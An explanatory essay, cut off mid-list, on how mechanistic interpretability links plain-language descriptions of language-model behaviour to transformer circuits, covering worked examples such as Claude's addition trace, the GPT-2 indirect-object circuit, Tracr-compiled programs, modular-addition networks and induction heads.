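# Connecting plain-language descriptions of model behaviour to transformer circuits

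## What a description says and what a transformer computes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Nearly all such models are transformers, which turn text into lists of numbers and run them through many layers of arithmetic. A semantic description is a statement in ordinary words about what a model or a part of it does or represents, such as "it recalls which state the city is in, then that state's capital". The arithmetic consists of matrices and vectors with no words attached to them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to connect semantic descriptions to this arithmetic.

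*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts mechanistic interpretability with behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box and uses only pairs of inputs and outputs. A mechanistic study also examines the parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. This is necessary because different procedures can produce the same output. For example, long addition and counting on one's fingers both give 95 for 36 + 59.

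### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave that sum to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked for a one-word answer and got 95. When they then asked how the model had arrived at it, the reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens to get 9.

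The team had also traced the computation itself, working through a more readable stand-in for parts of the network. The trace contains no carrying. It has two lines of work that run in parallel:

- One estimates size. Units that respond to adding something near 57 feed a unit for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a unit for "the sum is near 92".
- The other handles last digits. Units for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a unit that works like one entry in a memorised addition table, 6 + 9, and this feeds "the sum ends in 5".

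The two results meet at the output. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

The reply was therefore partly right. Its first step, adding 6 and 9, has a counterpart in the trace, but the carry and the separate column of tens do not. The team also traced the conversational version of the question and found the same units active, so the model had not switched methods. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to do arithmetic through the gradual adjustment of its parameters, and nothing in that process links the two skills.

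The main reason to believe the trace over the model's reply is that researchers could interfere with the units in the trace. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" units and ran the sum again. The last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently output 98. The tens digit had survived, and the new ones digit is what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but it produced 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiments are better evidence that the two paths are largely separate than for any detailed account of how the digits combine. Ameisen and colleagues describe the overall process as "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program".

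Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat each trace as a hypothesis about the real network until interventions support it.

The case separates what the model does (output 95) from what it reports about itself (carrying the one) and from what the network computes. "A size path and a last-digit path" is also a semantic description, written in English by people, but it is better grounded than the model's own because each phrase refers to identified parts of the network that an experimenter can change. Understanding those phrases requires some knowledge of the parts.

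### The residual stream

Much of the standard notation comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The models studied in that paper have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector for each token, and that vector becomes the starting value $x_0$ of the residual stream at the token's position.

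The residual stream is the running vector at each position, to which every component adds its output. A component here means an attention head or an MLP layer, two kinds of unit that the next part describes. Small models have a few hundred dimensions in this vector, and large ones may have tens of thousands. After the last layer it is simply a sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_c o_c$$

where $o_c$ is the output of component $c$. An unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities for the next token. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, each logit splits into separate shares, one for the starting vector and one for each component.

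A small example with a two-dimensional residual stream and two components shows this. Suppose the starting vector is (0.5, 0), component A adds (2, 0) and component B adds (0, 3), so the final vector is (2.5, 3). The vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in $W_U$ are (1, 1) for "95", (1, 0) for "92" and (0, 1) for "85". Each token's logit is the dot product of its row and the final vector.

| Token | Share of starting vector | Share of A | Share of B | Logit |
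|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 92 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 85 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Softmax gives "95" a probability of about 88%. Without component B, "95" and "92" both have a logit of 2.5 and a probability of about 48%. One could say that A supplies the rough size and B the last digit, and that without B the network cannot distinguish 92 from 95. The real model behaves somewhat like this. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the 6 + 9 units, the output spread over a range of five.

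The table shows only direct effects. In a deeper network, B's input might include A's output, and removing A would then change B's output too. Real transformers also rescale the residual vector each time a layer reads it, a step called layer normalization. The scaling factor depends on the input, so shares from different prompts are not directly comparable.

The coordinates have no meaning of their own. If we rotate the whole space by 45 degrees, the final vector becomes roughly (−0.35, 3.89) and the row for "95" becomes (0, 1.41). Their product is still 5.5, so the model's behaviour is unchanged. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis. An individual coordinate, such as "dimension 212 of the residual stream", is therefore not a promising thing to label.

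### Attention heads and MLP layers

Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. The model must use them to add 36 and 59, because it predicts the answer from the vector at the "=" sign, which starts out with no information about either number.

Each head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, and Elhage and colleagues showed that they always act in pairs. The first pair makes up the QK circuit:

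$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K, \qquad s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$. Softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and add up to one, with zero weight on later positions. The second pair makes up the OV circuit:

$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $h_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$. $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes when it attends there. A researcher can study either one while holding the other fixed. Both matrices are as wide as the residual stream, but their rank is at most the head dimension, typically 64 in the models of the 2021 paper, so a head reads from and writes to only a small part of the stream.

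Ameisen and colleagues take the attention weights as given and trace only what the heads write. Their account of the addition therefore includes the information that travels from "36" and "59" to the "=" sign, but doesn't explain why the heads attended to those two positions.

MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual vector by an input matrix, applies a curved function $\sigma$ to every resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix:

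$$m(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

An MLP layer's neurons are the numbers between its two matrices. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Because a nonlinear function sits between the two matrices, one cannot multiply them into a single matrix, as one can with pairs of matrices in an attention head.

*Circuit Tracing* shows that a unit cannot detect "the sum is 5" if it only adds up a contribution from each of two numbers and switches on when the total is above zero. Such a unit would have to be on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together, since the same four contributions appear in both. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the others must be positive as well, so the unit also comes on for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate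 step, such as the 6 + 9 unit in the trace. Lindsey and colleagues remark that many people have memorised the same one-digit sums. The size path also has an intermediate step, the unit for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which has no counterpart in the method taught at school.

### Features and superposition

So far, "unit" has meant what researchers call a feature, which is a direction or unit in activation space that they treat as representing one concept. Researchers speak of directions because an activation vector often seems to be roughly a sum $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \ldots$, where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $w_i$ is its direction. In the two-dimensional example, "near 92" and "ends in 5" were two such directions.

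Researchers use the term "feature" constantly, but its meaning is not fully settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* but did not commit firmly to any of them.

Few neurons in language models seem to stand for a single feature. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when many were active at once, but stored extra ones at overlapping angles when each feature was rarely active.

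In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through an example in which three features are represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative readings to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input exactly. If two features are active at strength 1, the readings after this step are ½, ½ and 0, so both features appear at half strength. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel, and no method of reading can distinguish that input from one with no active features. Packing features this tightly therefore works only if they rarely occur together.

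It is harder to establish how far this holds in large models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that actual language models show strong superposition and agree quantitatively with its toy model. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that feature directions must overlap because researchers have extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions. That argument depends on the count being accurate, but Shi and colleagues document extraction methods that split one feature of the network into several. They also document extracted directions that barely moved from their random starting points yet scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. They further point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. For example, a 45-degree rotation like the one above makes every neuron respond to two features whose directions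 do not overlap. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses, which seems fair.

### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Its nodes may be whole components or individual features. Ameisen and colleagues prefer features because, they argue, a whole head or MLP layer plays many unrelated roles across different texts. The addition circuit consists of the size path, the last-digit path and the connections between them. In the names "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", the word has a narrower meaning and refers to a matrix product inside a single head.

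The basic experiment on a circuit is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on a second prompt and puts the saved value in place of the one the model would have computed. If $a_c(x')$ is the activation at location $c$ on the first prompt, and $L(x)$ is a chosen logit on the second prompt, the effect of the patch is

$$L\big(x;\ a_c \leftarrow a_c(x')\big) - L(x)$$

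Lindsey and colleagues ran a version of this with features. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". With Oakland in place of Dallas, features for California become active and the model outputs "Sacramento". When the team suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento".

The result is good evidence that the model's answer passes through something that behaves like "which state". It is weaker evidence for that exact label, since features for "things to do with California" might have had the same effect. Replacements that were not US states needed a stronger patch to change the output, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit the circuit less naturally.

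### What is missing between the two

The equations above fully describe the network's computation, since they determine every activation and logit from the parameters and a prompt. They contain no concepts, so in the worked example, the statement that A supplies size and B supplies the last digit had to come from outside the table. The arithmetic would be the same with different labels or none.

Elhage and colleagues studied one of the simplest possible transformers, with one layer of attention and no MLP. They multiplied out its weights into tables that link tokens directly to tokens, and concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained. But one such table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries, and they compared their understanding of the model to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant regression. Some parts of a network may also be impossible to describe well in words. Barez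 and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not correspond to any category people can name.

The sentence "I carried the 1", by contrast, uses arithmetic concepts but doesn't specify an equation. A reader can't tell which position, layer or direction is supposed to hold the carry, and so can't say what pattern of activations would make the sentence false.

Fixing this requires a mapping from the words to the network, which assigns "the carry" to a specific part of the activations, and a test of that mapping. If some direction at the "=" sign holds the carry, replacing its value with the value from a sum that has no carry should change the answer from 95 to 85, because 3 + 5 without the extra 1 is 8. Causal abstraction is the formal theory of such tests, which compare interventions on a proposed algorithm with matching interventions on the network.

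Some tests support stronger claims than others, and Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The first level requires only that an activation carry some information about the feature. The second requires that a stated kind of decoder can read the feature's value accurately, and the third that researchers have recovered its actual direction. The fourth requires that a reconstruction built from the features can replace the original activations without changing the model's behaviour, and the fifth that intervening on the feature changes the output by the claimed route. The sixth requires that the account correctly predict the results of experiments that were not used to build it. The two-path account of 36 + 59 does well at the fifth level. Its record at the sixth is mixed, because one experiment gave 98, as one would expect, but another gave 91 where one would expect 92.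 The carrying account has not reached the first level, because no one has yet linked the carry to any activation.

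## Turning a description into a claim that can be tested

One way to make a sentence like "I carried the 1" testable is to restate it as a causal model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a function that computes its value from other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a fixed value and recomputing whatever depends on it. The plain-language words are separate from the causal model and are attached to it as labels. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) labels the variables and their values separately. In a model of images, for example, a variable might be labelled "brightness", with its values 0 and 1 labelled "dark" and "bright".

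A standard task is indirect object identification, in which a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary" as the next word. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this task to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Researchers still use the task because, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the answer is a single token and the prompts vary in controlled ways.

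### From one sentence to two algorithms

The first step is to define the behaviour and how to score it. Wang and colleagues used the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" as their score. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Results on other measures are less impressive. The correct name had an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably using a stricter definition of success.

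The next step is to choose the inputs and a contrast case. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. For contrast, they used the same templates with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name. To switch off a head, they replaced its output with its average output over these three-name prompts.

The third step is to name the intermediate variables and write the functions that link them. The semantic description "it outputs the name that is not repeated" fits at least two algorithms:

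- Find the duplicate and suppress it. A variable $P$ holds the position, 1 or 2, of the earlier name that matches the giver's name. The output is the name in the other position.
- Count the names. A variable $K$ holds a tally of how often each name occurs. The output is the name with the lowest count.

Both give "Mary" here and agree on every prompt in the original set, so we can't tell them apart by their outputs alone. The last step is to say what should change if one variable takes a different value. Suppose we take that value from a second prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and insert it while running the model on the first.

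| Algorithm | Value from first prompt | Value from second prompt | Output before swap | Output after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the duplicate | $P$ = 2 | $P$ = 1 | Mary | John |
| Counts names | Mary 1, John 2 | Mary 1, John 2 | Mary | Mary |

With $P = 1$, the first algorithm suppresses whatever name is in position 1. In the first prompt that name is Mary, so the output becomes John. The tally is the same in both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

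One experiment by Wang and colleagues bears on the counting algorithm, though they did not set out to test one. They replaced the outputs of the heads that seemed to detect the repetition with outputs from sentences that changed the position of the repeated name. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the next group of heads. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the fall was less than 8% as large. These heads therefore seem to pass on a position, which favours the first algorithm.

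This doesn't rule out every kind of counting. A tally that lists its counts by position ("first name 1, second name 2") would also change when the names swap places and would still give John. Prompts in which both names repeat, but one more often than the other, could distinguish this version from the duplicate-finder.

Wang and colleagues tested prompts in which both names occur twice, by adding a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day". Counting gives a tie here, while $P$ still points to John and the answer is still Mary. GPT-2's results fell between these two predictions. The logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and John outscored Mary 23% of the time. Adding a sentence about John instead did not cause a similar drop, so the length of the prompt was not the cause. Neither algorithm as written predicts this result, which is a good reason to include the set of inputs in the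 claim.

### The 2022 circuit

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later parts of the network. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. ("S" stands for the subject, John.)

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Token after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this token |
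| Duplicate Token Heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction Heads | Second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John" and supply the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | Last token | Attend to the second "John" and steer the Name Mover Heads away from John |
| Name Mover Heads | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
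| Negative Name Mover Heads | Last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Last token | Take over the copying when the Name Mover Heads are off |

The evidence for the Name Mover label is strong. The three heads with this label put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. When Wang and colleagues passed names through these heads' OV circuits, the same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for the Duplicate Token label is thinner, because Wang and colleagues did not check the weights to see how the Duplicate Token Heads detect a match or copy a position.

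The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference with everything else switched off, but it is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps as large as 87% of the original logit difference. This is partly because the model has redundant heads. Removing all three Name Mover Heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers out of their study, although the model fails at the task without the MLP layers after the first.

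The circuit is now so well known that newer language models can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 answer that describes the main classes of heads but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues, who were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. An AI agent that "rediscovers" this circuit therefore gives little evidence that it could analyse an unfamiliar one.

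### RASP and Tracr

A causal model can contain steps that no transformer could carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a programming language that leaves such steps out. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per token position. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as an MLP layer does. The `select` operation compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, which produces something much like an attention pattern. For each position, `aggregate` averages the values at the positions marked for it, much as an attention head does, and `selector_width` counts those positions.

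Here are the core steps of the two name algorithms, applied to the shortened input "Mary John John". Positions start at 0 in RASP, so the program adds 1.

```
same    = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
earlier = select(indices, indices, <)
pointer = aggregate(same and earlier, indices + 1)   # 0, 0, 2
counts  = selector_width(same)                       # 1, 2, 2
```

At the second "John", the third line looks up the position of the first, which is the job Wang and colleagues attribute to the Duplicate Token Heads. The fourth line counts, which raises a difficulty that isn't apparent from the English sentence. It stores a 2 at the first "John", so that position must take account of a later word. RASP allows this because Weiss and colleagues modelled transformer encoders, which attend in both directions. GPT-2 attends only backwards, so it would have to count at the second "John" or later.

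Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, went the rest of the way to matrices with a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Tracr works in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation into a component. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, `select` becomes $W_{QK}$ and `aggregate` becomes $W_{OV}$.
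4. It assigns the components to layers.
5. It gives every variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to the rest.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds a variable `is_x`, and one holds the answer. An MLP layer sets `is_x` to 1 wherever the token is "x". An attention head then attends evenly to the current and earlier positions and writes the average of `is_x` into the answer dimension. For the input "x a c x", the program gives 1, ½, ⅓ and ½.

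In a compiled network, the right label for each dimension is known in advance, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. Some have built benchmarks from RASP programs for this purpose. Trained networks are messier than compiled ones, which have no layer normalization and, unless someone compresses them, no superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled networks use only hard attention, which picks positions outright instead of weighting them smoothly, and often have more layers than they need.

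It is sometimes possible to go in the other direction, from a trained model to a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovered short, readable programs from small GPT-2-style models trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. These models are much simpler than a chatbot, and Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

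### Clocks, pizzas and the problem of level

Even an exact algorithm can be too detailed or not detailed enough. The best-studied case is modular addition, which adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by $n$. Clock arithmetic is addition modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59. Many of the networks placed each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. The paper describes two ways a network could compute the sum from these positions.

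The clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of $a$ by those of $b$, which attention makes possible. The logit for each candidate answer $c$ is

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big)$$

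The line from the centre through the midpoint reveals the sum, but the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. The logits inherit that factor:

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

On a 12-hour face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different values of $k$.

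The two algorithms should therefore produce different patterns of confidence. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with attention fixed to be uniform to one with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. The first network's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of $a-b$, while the second network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. They concluded that the first network ran the pizza algorithm and the second ran the clock algorithm.

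McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For instance, you can identify a number below 91 from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If dividing by 7 gives a remainder of 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If dividing by 13 gives a remainder of 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

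The number 59 is prime, so it has no such factors, but the networks do something similar with looser groups. Each neuron responds to numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Different circles put different numbers close together, and only the correct answer scores well on all of them. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a graph search that two programmers implement with different data structures.

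The abstract account makes predictions of its own. If a network uses $m$ randomly chosen circles, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 59$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 4.65, so five circles are enough. For $n = 590$, it takes seven. Earlier studies had found three to seven circles in networks of this type, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed that the number grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. The prediction does not depend on whether a network adds angles or takes midpoints.

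Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, later argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock description was wrong even at its own level. They downloaded the original "clock" network, examined groups of neurons in its first MLP layer, and found the same disc of midpoints as in the pizza network. They concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

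Whether two networks "run the same algorithm" depends partly on the level of description and partly on facts about the networks, so a testable claim has to specify the level. A higher-level description permits a looser match between algorithm and network, which means more networks fit it. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose matching can justify too many claims about what a system represents. Several accounts at the same level may also pass the same tests.

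### What a claim about beliefs adds

The claims so far use two vocabularies. "It outputs the name that is not repeated" is behavioural, since it relates only inputs and outputs. "It finds the position of the repeated name and suppresses that name" is algorithmic. People also describe models in psychological terms, for example by saying that GPT-2 believes John has the drink and wants to say who receives it. The circuit doesn't support that description, because its Duplicate Token Heads respond just as readily to repeated tokens in random, meaningless sequences.

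Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers will need something like the psychological vocabulary of beliefs and goals. These are propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. A list of active concepts doesn't show how the concepts combine. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a full proposition doesn't settle the attitude, since a system that believes lenders often refuse a certain group is very different from one that has this as its goal.

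Chalmers draws on two kinds of evidence for such claims. Evidence of information shows that an internal state correlates with some fact, and evidence of use shows that the state leads to behaviour that fits the fact. His examples include a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. The researchers found activations that tracked whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations from black to white, the network made moves that suited a white piece.

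Another of his examples shows how much more evidence a claim about belief can require. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as expected if its belief had changed. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called". A belief should link the tower to Rome and Rome to the tower, but the edit had changed how the model completes only one kind of sentence.

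One objection is that psychological words carry assumptions about people that may not hold for models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) makes this point about psychological tests. In one study, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether someone understands another person's false belief. When a second study made minor changes to the stories, performance fell sharply. A child's success is evidence of a general ability because psychologists have independent reasons to think children have one, and those reasons don't apply to a language model.

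Chalmers accepts that the psychology of AI may be quite unlike ours, but he expects one principle to hold: a system tends to do what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. He also proposes "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70.

This answers the worry about minds, but it makes the claims easy to satisfy. If a thermostat has goals, then learning that a language model has one tells us very little. The claim becomes informative when we specify which actions should change if the model's beliefs changed, including in situations unlike those that first suggested the goal.

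## Reading meaning directly from the weights

A researcher can multiply a network's weight matrices together and see what words the result suggests, rather than starting with a sentence and looking for it in the network. This works because $W_E$ and $W_U$ both link vectors to tokens, so multiplying a chain of matrices from one to the other gives a table with tokens along both sides.

Elhage and colleagues developed this approach in 2021 on their small attention-only models, leaving out biases and layer normalization to keep the algebra simple.

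### From matrices to tables of tokens

The simplest case is a transformer with no layers. Let $t$ be a vector with a 1 in the slot for the current token and 0 everywhere else. The logits are $W_U W_E\, t$, and the product $W_U W_E$ shows how much each current token raises or lowers the logit of each next token. This model can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

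With one layer of attention, the residual stream at position $i$ also contains what each head $h$ has written there. Multiplying everything by $W_U$ gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because it turns a product of layers into a sum over routes from input to output. The first term is the direct path from the current token. In the second, the table $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ shows how attending to each token changes the logit of every possible next token. The attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ depend on a table as well. Before softmax, the score is

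$$s_{ij} = t_i^{\top}\,\big(W_E^{\top} W^h_{QK} W_E\big)\, t_j$$

and the matrix in brackets has one entry for each pair of tokens.

Some semantic descriptions follow easily from these two tables. If a head's QK table gives larger numbers higher scores, and its OV table raises the logit of whichever number the head attends to, the head can be described as finding the largest number in a list and outputting it.

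### Skip-trigrams

The tables describe patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, the current token and a next token whose logit changes as a result. Here is a made-up example with one head. In the QK table, "in" and "at" both have a score of 3 with "keep", and all other scores are 0. The other two tables contain these entries:

| | "mind" | "bay" |
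|---|---|---|
| Direct path from "in" | 1 | −1 |
| Direct path from "at" | −1 | 1 |
| OV table, attending to "keep" | 4 | 4 |

Given the text "keep dogs in", the head puts $e^3/(e^3+1+1)$, or about 91%, of its attention on "keep". It therefore adds 0.91 × 4 = 3.64 to both logits.

| Text | Logit of "mind" | Logit of "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| dogs in | 1 | −1 |
| keep dogs in | 4.64 | 2.64 |
| keep dogs at | 2.64 | 4.64 |

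The weights show that when "keep" appears earlier and the current word is "in" or "at", the head makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The odds of "mind" over "bay" after "in" are about 7.4 to 1 with or without "keep", so the choice between them comes entirely from the direct path. Someone who saw only the strongest predictions would probably miss this and say that the head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay".

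A single head cannot do better, because its contribution is a product of two factors:

$$f(\text{source}, \text{current}, \text{next}) = f_1(\text{source}, \text{current}) \times f_2(\text{source}, \text{next})$$

The first factor is an attention weight, which is always positive. If the head raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", its OV entries for "mind" and "bay" must both be positive, so it also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Two heads could avoid this by handling one phrase each. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the expanded weights of trained one-layer models.

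Other entries are accurate but hard to understand without outside knowledge. In one, "Israel" followed later by "K" makes "nes" more likely, which makes sense if you know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Others depend on how the model splits text into tokens. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, so some heads attend from "R" back to "Ralph" and predict "alph".

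One can't always read the entries one at a time, because a head's attention weights add up to one, so more attention on one token means less on the others. If "keep dogs in" had a fourth token with a score of 5, attention on "keep" would fall from 91% to 12%, and the head would add only 0.47 to "mind", even though the entries for "keep" would be the same. A one-layer transformer can therefore compute things that no list of skip-trigrams can. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attention depends on all the earlier tokens, but their description of a one-layer model as a collection of skip-trigrams leaves this out.

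### Copying and eigenvalues

In one-layer models, most heads seem to devote much of their capacity to copying, which means that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues wanted to detect this without searching through billions of entries, so they used eigenvalues. If $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is a head's OV table, a vector $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ when

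$$Mv = \lambda v$$

Here $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens. A positive $\lambda$ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. The summary is also short, since a head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues.

A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the one-layer model Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which matched what they saw when they inspected the tables directly.

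The test can go wrong. For example, take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

A head's token-to-logit matrix can have eigenvalues of 1 and 2, both positive, even though attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, so positive eigenvalues show only that the head copies on average. "Copying" can also mean more than repeating a token. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that carried over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun.

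### Induction heads

With two layers, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first has written. When this affects the keys, and so determines which positions the second head attends to, Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition. Its best-known use is in induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", an induction head predicts "Sally" in these steps:

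1. At "Sally", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to "Aunt" and writes the information that the previous token was "Aunt".
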